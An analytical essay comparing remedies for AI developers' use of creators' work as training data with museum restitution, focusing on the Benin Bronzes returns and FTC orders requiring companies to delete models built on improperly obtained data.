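# What remedies for appropriated AI training data can learn from cultural property restitution

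## Four museum remedies and the claim that AI training takes creators' work

Cultural property restitution is the return of artworks, sacred objects, archives or human remains, or of their value, to people who lost them through theft, force or pressure. Many claims that museums receive concern property that the Nazis seized from Jewish owners, or objects that soldiers, officials and collectors took from colonised countries. Governments and museums have dealt with many such claims since the 1990s, leaving a record of who received what and after how many years.

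AI developers face a newer set of claims. They train their models on texts, images, recordings and other files, known as training data, and have gathered much of this material from the internet without asking the people who made it. Writers, illustrators, musicians, publishers and Indigenous communities have objected. Some want money, while others want the developer to destroy files, disclose what it used, or give them control over later use.

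In disputes over both museum collections and AI training data, a claimant (a person, heir, community or state) seeks a remedy from a holder of contested material (a museum, archive or AI developer). But unlike a family that has lost a painting, an illustrator whose drawings end up in training data still has the drawings. The model also blends their influence with that of millions of other works. A remedy that works in a museum dispute may therefore do little for the illustrator.

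### The four remedies

The most complete answer to a claim is to return ownership, through restitution or repatriation. Restitution means giving back something wrongly taken, or its value, to the person or group who lost it. In 2006, Austria returned five paintings by Gustav Klimt to Maria Altmann and her fellow heirs, whose family had lost them to the Nazis. Repatriation means returning an object or human remains to a country or community of origin. In 1999, the city of Glasgow gave the Lakota people a Ghost Dance shirt from the site of the 1890 massacre at Wounded Knee. The two often coincide, but the Klimt case was restitution without repatriation, since Altmann lived in Los Angeles and the paintings left Vienna for the United States.

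Both kinds of return transfer title, which is legal ownership. Custody is the physical possession and care of an object, and either can change hands without the other. Under shared custody, the holder and the claimant divide possession, care or display, whatever they agree about title. In 2024 the British Museum and the Victoria and Albert Museum lent 32 gold and silver objects from the Asante royal court to a museum in Kumasi, Ghana, for three years but kept title. Many of the objects were spoils of Britain's nineteenth-century wars with the Asante.

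Provenance is the documented history of who owned an object and how each owner got it. Researchers reconstruct it from sale catalogues, inventories, letters and the labels on the backs of frames. In 2013, Dutch museums announced that they had found 139 works with suspect provenance in their own collections. This research does not return objects by itself, but heirs cannot claim a painting without knowing where it is.

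Compensation means paying the claimant instead of returning the object. In 2010 the Leopold Museum in Vienna paid $19 million to the estate of Lea Bondi Jaray, a Jewish art dealer, and kept the Egon Schiele portrait that a Nazi had taken from her.

### Why most returns rest on ethics

A claimant who sues a museum usually faces two obstacles. One is the time limit for bringing a claim, which in many countries ran out decades before the family or community found the object. The other is the legal protection for good-faith buyers, who paid for an object without knowing it was stolen. Under English law, the original owner has six years to sue after someone buys a stolen object in good faith, and then loses title. Italian law can make a good-faith buyer the owner immediately. Claims from former colonies face further problems. The colonial power had often written the rules under which its officers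 took things, and the main treaty on illicit trade in cultural property, which UNESCO's member states adopted in 1970, does not cover earlier takings. Statutes in Britain and France also restrict what national museums may give away.

Museums have mostly returned objects because of a code of ethics, a government policy or public embarrassment, which leaves a good deal of power with the holder. There are exceptions, such as Austria's return of the Klimts after the US Supreme Court allowed Altmann to sue in 2004 and the two sides agreed to arbitration.

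The best-known policy of this kind is the Washington Principles on Nazi-Confiscated Art, which 44 governments endorsed at a conference in December 1998. The eleven principles are not binding. The governments agreed to identify looted art that had not been returned, open archives, publicise what they found and encourage pre-war owners and their heirs to come forward. They accepted that claimants' evidence would have gaps because of the time that had passed and the circumstances of the Holocaust. When an owner or heir is found, the principles call for prompt steps towards a "just and fair solution", which may vary with the facts of the case. The phrase covers any agreed outcome, from return to payment. This breadth has made settlements easier to reach but has also let holders offer less than the object's return. In 2024 more than twenty governments endorsed a set of best practices that names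 restitution as the primary just and fair solution.

### How a work enters a model

To collect training data, programs crawl the web and download what they find or record where it is. Developers have often trained image generators on LAION-5B, a dataset that pairs nearly five billion images with text descriptions, according to the philosopher Goetze's *AI Art is Theft* (2024). *ARTificial* (2024), an essay in the Yale Law Journal, explains that the dataset holds only web addresses and captions, so developers must still download the pictures to train on them. Whatever the source, developers usually copy the works into a dataset, format them and use them for training and testing, according to an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2025).

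In the simplest account of training, a language model receives a passage with the next word missing and guesses it. A procedure then compares the guess with the real word and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, to make the right word more likely next time. The developer repeats this an enormous number of times. Many image generators learn differently. The developer adds random noise to a picture in small steps until only noise remains, and the model learns to undo each step. When a user later types a description, the model starts from pure noise and gradually removes it until an image that fits the description appears.

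A single drawing therefore slightly adjusts a great many weights, and its adjustments are mixed with those from every other work. The model does not look the drawing up when it makes a new image. Some models can still closely reproduce passages or images from their training data, which researchers call memorisation. Goetze cites an experiment in which computer scientists got image generators to produce what were essentially low-resolution duplicates of training pictures, but adds that such cases are uncommon. Courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions in November 2025 on whether the weights themselves contain copies.

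Once training ends, the model runs without the training files, so the developer can delete them or keep them for the next model. A claimant who gets the files deleted removes a copy that the developer might use again but does not change the existing model.

### The argument that training is theft

In 2023 the Center for Artistic Inquiry and Reporting published an open letter that called AI image generation "effectively the greatest art heist in history". Goetze sides with the protesting artists but treats the comparison as a figure of speech, because it is literally false. A heist removes a work from its proper place and deprives the owner of it, while collecting digital images deprives nobody of an original.

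Plagiarism does not describe AI training much better. Close copies are rare, but imitation of an artist's style is common and harms artists. In 2022, users of the image generator Stable Diffusion found that they got better fantasy scenes by adding the name of the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski to their requests, and Rutkowski and others report falling interest in their commissioned work. But beginners also learn by imitating artists they admire. Style theft makes some uses of the tools wrong, but it leaves open whether training them was wrong.

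Goetze concludes that developers who train models on artists' work steal the artists' labour. The argument borrows from the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke, who held that people own themselves and therefore their labour, and that they come to own what they make by mixing that labour with materials they are entitled to use. On this view, artists own their work because they make it from materials that belong to nobody, such as language, ideas, stories and techniques. A developer who takes that work to build a model is like a baker who makes a cake from stolen grain. The baker's added work gives no right to the cake. The comparison develops one that a digital artist posted online, in which robots harvest a farmer's wheat without consent and deliver it to bakers. Goetze's argument differs from Karl Marx's account of exploitation, in which workers sell their labour for less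 than its worth, because the artists never sold anything to the developers.

Goetze answers two objections to calling AI training theft. The first is that a thief who takes grain leaves the owner without it, while the owner of a copied image still has the image. Goetze replies that theft need not involve loss, and that all its kinds involve using, without consent, something over which another person has a claim of ownership. The second objection is that human artists constantly learn from one another's work and seldom ask, so if training is theft, most art is too. Goetze replies that artists who post their work online accept that other people will learn from it. They had no such understanding about mass collection for AI, much as people who posted news for their friends on Facebook had not agreed to advertising profiles. Goetze concludes that developers have to ask when there is no established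 shared expectation about how the work will be used.

Goetze also argues that image generators are unfair. They work at a speed and scale that no human borrower can match, and they take opportunities from artists who were already badly off while large technology companies collect the gains. This seems weaker as an argument about theft, because a model trained only on licensed pictures would compete with illustrators just as hard, and nobody would say that its developer had stolen anything. Goetze comes close to granting this, observing that the unfair distribution would persist even if artists received royalties. That implies that payment for past use would leave part of the harm in place.

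The argument therefore depends on consent, and especially on what one assumes when no custom exists. Goetze relies on the view that taking information from others is generally impermissible unless an accepted norm allows it. The legal scholars Lawrence Lessig and Jessica Litman, whom Goetze discusses, think that online culture depends on a norm closer to the opposite, and that having to ask permission every time would stifle new work. Readers who share their view will not find the labour argument compelling, whatever they think of Locke.

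Goetze's case ends with a comparison to colonial taking. It draws on Shoshana Zuboff's "conquest pattern", in which a powerful party appropriates a resource, declares a right to it and profits from it at the expense of the people who had it before. Zuboff finds this pattern in both the Spanish conquest of Central America and Google's conduct on the web. Other writers speak of data colonialism. The colonial comparison is more apt than the heist comparison because it concerns unequal power and missing consent, which don't require an object to have moved. It is weakest on the scale of the loss, because colonised peoples lost land, and many lost their lives, while artists stand to lose income and control over their work.

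### Two replies

Technology companies answer that training only analyses works. Claims Journal's *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright 'Fair Use' Ruling Against One-Time Competitor* (2025) summarises their case: AI systems study copyrighted material to learn to create new content. In *AI and Copyrights* (2026), the industry association CCIA defends training as lawful in the United States. EU law has a category that suits the argument, text and data mining, which means automated analysis of digital material to produce information such as patterns, trends and correlations. This is a fair description of the weights, but it does not settle whether the earlier copying is allowed. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court, treats training as involving acts of reproduction and then asks whether an exception covers them. Analysis is therefore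 a reason for permitting the copies, and one can accept it as a legal reason while still agreeing with Goetze that the developer should have asked.

In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) argues that copyright still applies to what a trained model produces, so training is not the only stage at which the law can protect creators, nor necessarily the most effective one. That protection helps an author whose paragraphs reappear in a chatbot's answer, but not one whose books were used only to train the model. For the training stage, Biga favours the EU's rule, which lets rights holders opt out, but concedes that no set of rules can maximise both access to data and the returns to its owners.

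*ARTificial* replies differently, accepting much of the moral complaint. The essay says AI systems threaten creative workers' livelihoods by unethically appropriating their work, and insists that this labour should be paid, but it objects to copyright as the remedy. Litigation is slow and expensive and favours wealthy parties, and most of the current lawsuits have large companies on both sides. The intermediaries who usually collect copyright income may keep the money. In a class action, some people entitled to payment will never claim it, and members have little say over strategy. Stronger copyright would also reward illustrators and novelists while doing nothing for the low-paid workers who label and moderate training data. These predictions about who gets paid can be checked against actual settlements.

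Goetze and *ARTificial* disagree less than their titles suggest. Goetze makes an ethical case, expressly not a claim about current copyright law, and notes that the US Supreme Court has rejected the idea that effort alone creates copyright. Museums have faced the same gap between what the law will enforce and what people think they owe.

### Where the law stands in late 2026

By early November 2026, US courts had not settled whether AI training counts as fair use, a defence that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*). In June 2025 one federal judge accepted the defence for Anthropic's training on books but not for its library of pirated copies (Techdirt, 2025, *Judge Alsup*). Another ruled for Meta in a case that authors had brought, and both decisions depended on the particular facts (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Courts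 Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*). In the first appeals ruling, on 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit rejected the fair-use defence of Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search engine on summaries of court rulings from its competitor Thomson Reuters. The search engine did not generate new content, so the ruling may have little bearing on chatbots (Claims Journal, 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*). Music publishers are also suing Anthropic over song lyrics. The judge heard argument on 21 October without ruling, and nine days later called the company's fair-use arguments "slippery" (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer': Fair Use Fight Irks Anthropic Judge*). In the European Union, a copyright exception lets developers copy works for text and data mining, provided that rights holders can opt out (European Commission's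 IP Helpdesk, 2026). Szpunar advised the EU court on 3 November 2026 that the exception generally covers training, but not where the developer draws on plainly illegal sources such as pirate sites (Cornelißen, 2026, *EuGH-Gutachten*). His opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule. Japan is more permissive. Since 2019 its copyright act has allowed the use of works for data analysis, with no opt-out, unless the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner.

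### Five questions for every case

The law on AI training is unsettled, and people claiming objects from museums often have no legal route. What claimants have actually obtained is therefore a better guide than the legal rules. Five questions help identify what a claimant obtained, and they apply to a bronze as well as to a dataset.

It is usually clear what was taken when a painting is claimed, even if the circumstances are disputed. This is less clear with training data, where the thing taken might be a file, the labour behind it, or a share of the market. Thomson Reuters could point to thousands of its summaries, but an illustrator with a recognisable style would find it harder to identify what the developer has.

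Heirs, states and communities all bring claims to museums, sometimes competing for the same object. A copyright claim belongs to the copyright owner, often a publisher or record label rather than the person who did the work. A community whose elders sang for a visiting researcher may not own any copyright.

The Washington Principles ease the claimant's burden of proof by allowing for gaps in the record. Claimants against AI developers have had no such help. The Hungarian publisher Like Company accused Google of training its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. Advocate General Szpunar saw no evidence of this, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on his opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, which he considered hypothetical, and to focus on articles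 that the chatbot fetches live to answer users.

A claimant may receive title, custody, information, money, the deletion of files, or an apology alone. The value of each depends on what the holder keeps.

Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020. Ross shut down its search engine in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, and lost its appeal in 2026.

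## The Benin Bronzes: returning ownership

The claim to the Benin Bronzes covers more objects, and rests on a better documented theft, than most claims on museums. The bronzes come from the Kingdom of Benin, whose capital, Benin City, is now in Edo State in southern Nigeria, not in the neighbouring Republic of Benin. Despite the name, the group includes carved ivory and wood, and much of the metal is brass. Edo artists made the objects for the royal court from the sixteenth century onwards, to honour dead kings, to be used in ritual and to record the kingdom's history. Between 2021 and autumn 2026, museums in Europe and the United States transferred ownership of more than 1,500 of them, but far fewer have gone to Nigeria.

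### The attack of 1897

In the 1890s Benin was one of the last independent kingdoms in West Africa, and its king, the Oba, stood in the way of British plans to control the region's trade. James Phillips, the acting consul general of the British protectorate on the coast, wanted to depose him. *Traditional Institutions and Cultural Heritage Law* (Obiora, 2025) quotes Phillips's hope that ivory from the king's house would cover the cost. In January 1897 Phillips set out for Benin City with a small party, and Benin fighters killed him and most of the other Europeans. The British government ordered a punitive expedition. British forces arrived on 8 February and left on the 21st, having killed thousands of people and ruined the city, according to New Lines Magazine's *Nigeria Debates the Fate of Returning Benin Bronzes*. They exiled the Oba, Ovonramwen, to Calabar.

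The troops also emptied the palace. Ships took thousands of objects to London for sale, while others stayed in colonial Nigeria and reached Western museums later, according to the German Lost Art Foundation's *Ownership of all Berlin "Benin bronzes" transferred to Nigeria*. More than 130 museums in 20 countries eventually acquired pieces (Miansoni, 2026, *Switzerland returns 18 looted Benin Bronzes to Nigeria*). Estimates of the total reach about 10,000, but nobody knows how many are in private hands.

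Many holders acquired their bronzes several sales after the soldiers took them. At least 14 of the Smithsonian Institution's bronzes were gifts from the financier Joseph Hirshhorn. Others passed from two property developers to the Walt Disney Company, which gave them to the Smithsonian in 2007, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Smithsonian Returns a Trove of Benin Bronzes to Nigeria*. Museum de Fundatie in the Dutch city of Zwolle owned a plaque that its founder had bought from an Amsterdam dealer in 1937. A dealer in France had owned it before that. A lawsuit over such an object would face the time limits and good-faith purchase rules that defeat most claims.

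The claimants have had to prove little, because British records document the attack and the holders have done most of the research on individual pieces. Eight Swiss museums spent several years tracing their Benin objects with Nigerian partners, and they gave up pieces after concluding only that these were "most likely" loot from 1897. Museum de Fundatie also acted on a probability, according to Artdaily's *Dutch museum returns Benin bronze plaque to royal palace* (2026). An illustrator who suspects that a developer trained on certain drawings has no such record and no holder willing to search its own files.

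### Titles pass while objects stay

Benin's kings were asking for the objects before Nigeria became independent in 1960. The recent returns began in October 2021, when Jesus College, Cambridge, gave up a bronze cockerel. The University of Aberdeen returned a bronze head of an Oba a day later. Obiora quotes Neil Curtis, of the university's museums, on the reason: "we didn't feel we had a moral title".

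Germany then acted on a much larger scale. Its government opened negotiations with Nigeria in 2021, and in July 2022 the two countries signed a Joint Declaration that set the framework for returns from all German museums. The museums' owners then signed their own contracts under this framework. The Berlin contract, signed in August 2022, transferred title to 512 works, which the German Lost Art Foundation described as the largest transfer yet of museum objects from a colonial context. About a third of the works were to stay in Berlin on loan for an initial ten years and be shown at the Humboldt Forum. New Lines Magazine puts the total for Germany at 1,130 objects.

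In December 2022 German representatives brought 22 objects to Abuja. New Lines Magazine, writing after August 2023, still reported only those 22 as handed over. The Berlin loans explain only some of the objects that stayed in Germany. Hundreds of others had become Nigerian property and could have been sent, but Nigeria had no finished museum for them and its institutions were arguing over who should have them.

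Until 2022 Berlin could refuse a request from Nigeria to return the pieces that remain there. Since the transfer of title, Nigeria has been the lender, and when the loan ends it can bring the pieces home or agree to a new term.

Other holders combined transfer and loan in much the same way. The Smithsonian transferred ownership of 29 bronzes in October 2022, kept nine on loan and announced that the other 20 would go to Nigeria. Google Arts & Culture's *Benin Bronzes* lists the nine as on show in Washington until the end of 2026. The Horniman Museum in south London gave up title to 72 objects that November, sent six back and borrowed the rest. A display that opened there in December 2024 includes 24 of them, according to the museum's *New Benin display at the Horniman includes returned ‘bronzes’ on loan*.

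In June 2025 the Dutch state, by contrast, handed over all 119 objects it was restituting, most of them from the national collection in Leiden. Switzerland transferred title to 28 objects on 20 March 2026. Eighteen arrived in Lagos on 29 June, and ten are staying in Zurich and Geneva on loan, according to the Federal Department of Home Affairs' *Restitution to Nigeria* (2026). In early November 2026 Sweden restituted 39 objects, three years after its government had approved the request. Boztas's *Swedish museums restitute objects to Nigeria and Bolivia* (2026) reports that six Benin objects will stay in Sweden for ten years, though it is unclear whether those six are among the 39.

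The University of Cambridge took longest to complete the legal transfer. Nigeria asked for 116 objects in January 2022, the university's council agreed in July, and the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, gave permission in December. Ownership did not pass until February 2026, and none of the objects had been moved by the end of June. The University of Cambridge's *Cambridge University returns legal ownership of 116 Benin artefacts* says that 17 will stay on loan for at least three years and that the university will arrange transport for most of the rest.

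| Holder | Title passed | Objects | Moved to Nigeria | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German public museums | From July 2022 | About 1,130 | 22 (December 2022; no later count) | Federal museums commission |
| Smithsonian | October 2022 | 29 | 20 (announced) | Federal museums commission |
| Horniman Museum | November 2022 | 72 | 6 | Federal museums commission |
| Netherlands | June 2025 | 119 | 119 | Federal museums commission; the Oba also received them at his palace |
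| Museum de Fundatie | November 2025 | 1 | 1 (October 2026) | The Oba; accounts differ on who took title |
| University of Cambridge | February 2026 | 116 | None by the end of June 2026 | Federal museums commission, under an agreement with the palace |
| Switzerland | March 2026 | 28 | 18 (June 2026) | Federal museums commission |
| Sweden | November 2026 | 39 | 33 to 39 | Federal museums commission |

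These holders together gave up title to about 1,530 objects, of which roughly 220, or about one in seven, are known to have moved or were due to move immediately. The German figure makes up most of the total and is old, so the true share may be higher. Excluding Germany, the share is about half. Later returns also tend to be more complete than those of 2022, although Cambridge is an exception.

### Why the British Museum has not followed

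The British Museum has more than 900 objects from the Kingdom of Benin. Nigeria formally asked for their return in October 2021, and the museum has refused, saying the law does not allow it to give up its collection. The British Museum Act 1963 generally bans disposal, with only narrow exceptions, as Withers' *National museums and the ex gratia regime* explains. The exceptions include duplicates and objects unfit to keep. The trustees may lend objects, but lending does not transfer ownership.

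In 2005 the trustees wanted to return four drawings that the Gestapo had stolen from Arthur Feldmann, a Czech collector. The High Court ruled that a moral obligation to his family did not override the Act's ban. Parliament responded in 2009 with a statute that allows national museums to return objects lost in the Nazi era, but it has passed nothing similar for colonial loot.

The Horniman and the University of Cambridge are charities with no such statute over their collections, so they needed only to satisfy the charity regulator. A 2022 reform of charity law made it easier for charities to hand over property for moral reasons, and in Withers' view trustees of national museums could have used it to override the restrictions in their own statutes. Ministers did not bring these provisions into force until November 2025, and they then excluded the national museums, according to The Art Newspaper's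 *New UK law makes restitution easier but excludes national museums* (2025). A parliamentary committee criticised the way they had done it. The government has since agreed to reconsider the exclusion of the sixteen institutions by February 2027, according to Bates Wells' *DCMS commits to review exclusion of national statutory museums and galleries* (2026).

The museum is right about the law, but successive governments have chosen to keep that law, most recently in 2025. We don't know what the trustees would do if they were free to decide, and the ban means they don't have to say.

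### Three Nigerian claimants

A European museum that had decided to give up its bronzes had to name a new owner in the contract, and three candidates in Nigeria had serious reasons to want ownership.

The National Commission for Museums and Monuments is the federal body that looks after Nigeria's heritage. It has the staff, museums and legal authority to deal with foreign governments, and its supporters think every Nigerian should be able to see the bronzes. European museums were also comfortable with the commission. The historian Barnaby Phillips told New Lines Magazine that they are used to museums dealing with museums and governments with governments.

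Godwin Obaseki, then governor of Edo State, which covers the territory of the old kingdom, backed a new Edo Museum of West African Art in Benin City. It was a project of the Legacy Restoration Trust, designed by the architect David Adjaye. Its appeal was that a modern museum in the city the objects came from could draw visitors and exchange works with museums abroad. Many Western institutions understood that their bronzes would go on display there, and some may have helped to pay for it, according to Returning Heritage's *Cambridge University’s transfer of legal title of Benin artefacts to Nigeria* (2026).

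Oba Ewuare II, the great-great-grandson of the king whom the British exiled, wanted the objects in a royal museum on the palace grounds. His claim resembles a family's claim to a painting. The British took many of the bronzes from his ancestor's palace in 1897, before Nigeria or Edo State existed. His predecessors had asked for them back, and the dynasty still lives on the same site. The Oba accepted that the federal government could take delivery, but only to pass the objects on to their original owner, and he treated the state museum as an attempt to divert them.

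In March 2023, shortly before leaving office, President Muhammadu Buhari issued a decree that formally gave the Oba ownership of returned bronzes and made him responsible for managing them. The commission said the decree had "blindsided" it and was incompatible with Nigerian law. Critics feared that the public would lose access to the bronzes, since the palace is rarely open, and that any income from visitors would go to the royal household. Cambridge put the return of its bronzes on hold, and other European museums also hesitated.

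Obiora, a legal scholar, reads the decree in a way that narrows the dispute. English law treats an owner as someone who can exclude everyone else, but customary law in the region never gave a ruler that kind of ownership over communal property. Obiora relies on *Amodu Tijani v Secretary, Southern Nigeria*, a land case in which the Privy Council, then the highest court for British colonies, adopted an older description of a chief as to some extent a trustee, who had to consult the elders before disposing of anything important. On this reading, the Oba owns the bronzes on behalf of the Edo people and owes them access. The weakness is that the decree did not say who would enforce this duty. Obiora also observes that the people of Benin mostly watched the governor and the palace argue.

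In February 2025 the Oba signed a compromise agreement that lets the commission bring back, conserve, store and exhibit the bronzes. Olugbile Holloway, the commission's director general, told Reuters that the Oba had no building to show them in and that the planned royal museum would eventually take them, according to Our Today's *Nigeria’s museum agrees with royal ruler on custody of Benin Bronzes* (2025). The agreement in effect repeated inside Nigeria what Germany had done in Berlin, leaving ownership with one party and care with another. The large Dutch return followed within four months, and Cambridge transferred title a year later.

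The quarrel over buildings continued after the agreement. In November 2025 protesters broke up a preview of the state-backed museum, by then called the Museum of West African Art, and demanded that the Oba control it. The museum postponed its opening indefinitely.

Museums still name different recipients when they return works. The Museum of Fine Arts, Boston (2025) says it returned two works to the Oba in June 2025 and left the commission to deliver them. For the Zwolle plaque, Artdaily reports that documents signed in November 2025 transferred ownership to the royal family, while Museum de Fundatie names the commission as the recipient. Its director handed the plaque to the Oba in person on 20 October 2026. The difference hardly matters as long as the agreement lasts, but if the Oba and a future government fell out, a court would have to decide what each set of papers meant.

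### The claim of descendants of enslaved people

The Restitution Study Group, a New York non-profit led by Deadria Farmer-Paellmann, also claims an interest in the bronzes on behalf of descendants of people enslaved through the Atlantic trade. It argues that European traders paid Benin for captives with manillas, horseshoe-shaped brass bracelets, and that the kingdom's casters melted these down to make the bronzes. By this reasoning, the captives' descendants have a share in the objects, and returning them only to Nigeria or the Oba would reward the heirs of the people who sold the captives. The group also wants some of the bronzes to stay in museums where Black Americans can see them. In October 2022 it asked a federal court in Washington to stop the Smithsonian's transfer. The court declined, and the suit later failed.

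Part of the factual basis is sound. The geochemist Tobias Skowronek and colleagues reported in 2023 that the metal of many bronzes closely matches manillas made with ore from the German Rhineland. But manillas also bought pepper, ivory and cloth, so nobody can say which plaques contain metal traded for people. Farmer-Paellmann's reasoning partly resembles the case of Goetze's baker, who gains no right to a cake made from stolen grain, though the brass never belonged to the captives. Traders exchanged them for it, which is a worse wrong than stealing materials but gives a less direct claim to ownership of the finished work. The argument seems weak to most lawyers as a claim to title. It is harder to dismiss as a claim to a say in how museums show the bronzes or to a share of the income from them, but none of the returns has provided for either.

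### Access and conditions

Opponents of return have long argued that the public will see less of the objects afterwards, and for the first few years the evidence supported them. The cockerel and the Aberdeen head went to the palace, which few people can visit, and the commission put the 22 German pieces into secure storage.

Public access to the returned bronzes had improved by late 2026 but was still limited. Visitors have been able to see several at the National Museum in Benin City, which Returning Heritage calls less than state of the art. *Nigeria welcomes largest number of Benin Bronzes*, from Restitution Matters, reports that the museum in Lagos was to keep four of the Dutch objects. The Lagos museum was also to show some of the Swiss objects, but most of those were to go into storage in Benin City. A new gallery in Benin City, with the private company Coronation Group as partner,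 is to show a selection of the Dutch returns, but it was still only planned when Switzerland returned its objects in June. The royal museum has no funding. Aliu's (2026) *Returned Benin artefacts to go on public display* reports that in October 2026 the organisers of the Oba's tenth coronation anniversary announced a public exhibition of returned objects.

A fair comparison also has to count the objects that museums abroad keep off display. The Horniman shows 24 of its 72 pieces, which is a relatively high share. Access also depends on where people live. Few people in Benin City can travel to London or Zurich, and a University of Zurich account of its own return describes Nigerian children responding to the objects more directly than European school classes do. Thefts from the British Museum's own collection have made it harder to argue that objects are secure only in Europe. The remaining,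 narrower objection is that a return without a building ready to receive the objects can take them off display for years, as some early returns did.

It does not follow that the former holder may set terms. Germany's Foreign Office said that it had attached no conditions to the return of the bronzes, and that Nigerians would decide who received them and who looked after them. If an object was stolen, its owner does not have to explain to the former holder what happens to it next. Museums already accept this for families. Maria Altmann and her fellow heirs sold all five Klimts within a year of getting them back, four of them at auction, yet nobody suggested that Austria should have kept the paintings so the public could see them. Asking more of an African king than of heirs in Los Angeles needs a justification, and the interest of the public in Berlin is not a sufficient one.

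Obiora's account of ownership offers a better argument for conditions. If the Oba or the commission holds the bronzes for a community, members of that community can demand to see them. That claim against the recipient belongs to the Edo people, not to the Humboldt Forum. A European museum that wants to help can pay for storage and training, which the Benin City artist Enotie Ogbebor thinks the former holders owe in any case.

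Few of the returns were as unconditional as the German statement suggests. The large transfers of 2022 came with loan agreements, and Cambridge kept title for three years while Nigerians settled their differences. Nigeria may well have wanted the loans. Ogbebor, for one, would like the works to stay on view abroad so long as Nigerians own them. But an owner who is offered title and a ten-year loan in the same negotiation is somewhat less free to refuse the loan than one who gets the objects first and is then asked to lend them.

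### Possession and rival claimants in training data

The bronzes in Berlin show that a holder can give up title while keeping possession, and that this is worth something to the claimant. A developer could similarly keep its copies of a set of recordings while accepting that the people who made them decide what it may use them for, and for how long. Most authors already own the copyright in their work, so a bare acknowledgement of their title would add little. Nigeria also gained a borrower that has to ask again when the loan ends, which most authors don't have. A transfer of title would matter much more to a community whose songs legally belong to a collector or an archive.

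A loan of data would also need a term giving the owner a say over any model the developer trained during the loan. When the Berlin loan ends, the museum can return the objects and keep nothing of them, but deleting borrowed files does not change a model already trained on them.

The Benin returns also show that rival claims can delay restitution. Cambridge had every permission it needed by December 2022, but the question of who should receive the objects was the main thing that held it up for the next three years. The same problem arises whenever several parties have a claim on one work, as authors and publishers do with the same book. Leaving the choice to the claimants, as Germany did, respects them, but it worked because Nigeria had a national body that could take delivery for everyone, and illustrators scattered across the world have no such body. Waiting until the claimants agree is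 worse, because the holder keeps the material in the meantime and has no reason to hurry.

A better rule would first remove the disputed thing from the holder's control, then divide it. The developer would pay any money into a fund it does not control. Decisions about use could follow the Oba's agreement with the commission, in which the owner keeps the right and appoints a competent body to exercise it. The rule also has to specify who can object and by what date. The Restitution Study Group went to court only days before the Smithsonian signed, after the terms had been settled without it.

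## Orders to delete trained models

Once a model has been trained, deleting a claimant's files does not change it, so a remedy must apply to the model itself to change anything. Since 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made several companies destroy models, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. Disgorgement normally means that a wrongdoer hands over an illicit gain, but when a company erases a model, nobody receives it. The claimant sees the use end and perhaps gets some satisfaction.

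### The Everalbum order

Everalbum, a Californian company, ran Ever, an app for storing and organising photos and videos, and developed face-recognition technology for business customers. The FTC alleged that the company misled users about when it would apply face recognition to their pictures, and falsely told them it would delete the pictures of anyone who deactivated an account. According to the complaint, Everalbum combined millions of faces from users' photos with faces from public datasets to develop its technology.

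The company settled, and the order became final in May 2021. Everalbum had 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts, and 90 days to delete the face embeddings (numerical descriptions that let a computer compare faces) it had made without users' express consent. Within the same 90 days it had to destroy every model and algorithm it had developed "in whole or in part" from users' photos. This last requirement was unusual. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", and that the commission had previously let violators keep algorithms built on ill-gotten data, according to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*. In the one earlier case, in 2019, the FTC ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy algorithms derived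 from Facebook users' data, but that firm was already bankrupt.

The FTC checked compliance mainly by requiring sworn statements. Its 20-year order required Everalbum to confirm each deletion under penalty of perjury, keep records and supply documents on request. The World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to publish the company's compliance report. The FTC (2021) agreed in a letter, which also explained that the law did not allow a fine for a first offence. In the report, Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, stated that it had sworn to all three deletions on time and that none of the technology it sold had been trained on Ever users' data. It had already told the press that the deletions were complete when the order became final, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*.

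The public evidence that the models have been deleted is the company's statement, made under penalty of perjury. That penalty is a real deterrent, but outsiders cannot check that the last copy of a model's weights is gone the way they can visit a museum to check that a plaque has left.

Ever's users received no money. The app had closed in September 2020, before the FTC announced the settlement. Paravision stayed in business and reported that it ranked among the best in the world in tests of face-recognition vendors. It said its products now learned from public datasets, employees who had consented and pictures bought from suppliers required to get consent. The result can be read as proportionate, since the company lost what it had wrongly built and then built something else. But Paravision also kept its customers, its engineers and whatever they had learned while the Ever photos were in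 use.

### Later orders and much larger models

The next company required to delete algorithms was WW, formerly Weight Watchers, whose Kurbo app offered weight-loss coaching to children. In 2022 the FTC accused it of collecting children's data without the parental consent required by COPPA, the US law on children's online privacy. WW paid a fine and agreed to delete all work product that came from the data, including algorithms, according to Student Privacy Compass' *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. In 2023 Amazon's doorbell-camera company Ring agreed to delete models derived from customers' videos that its staff had reviewed unlawfully, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete face images and the algorithms developed from them. A 2024 order required the antivirus company Avast to delete algorithms derived from its customers' browsing histories.

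None of these products was a large generative model. Face-recognition networks of the time typically had tens of millions of weights, and a company could train a replacement at modest cost. *AI Model Disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2023), written at Amazon's cloud division, put the largest networks at hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights. The companies from WW onwards also settled, so no judge had to rule on a developer's objection that destruction went too far.

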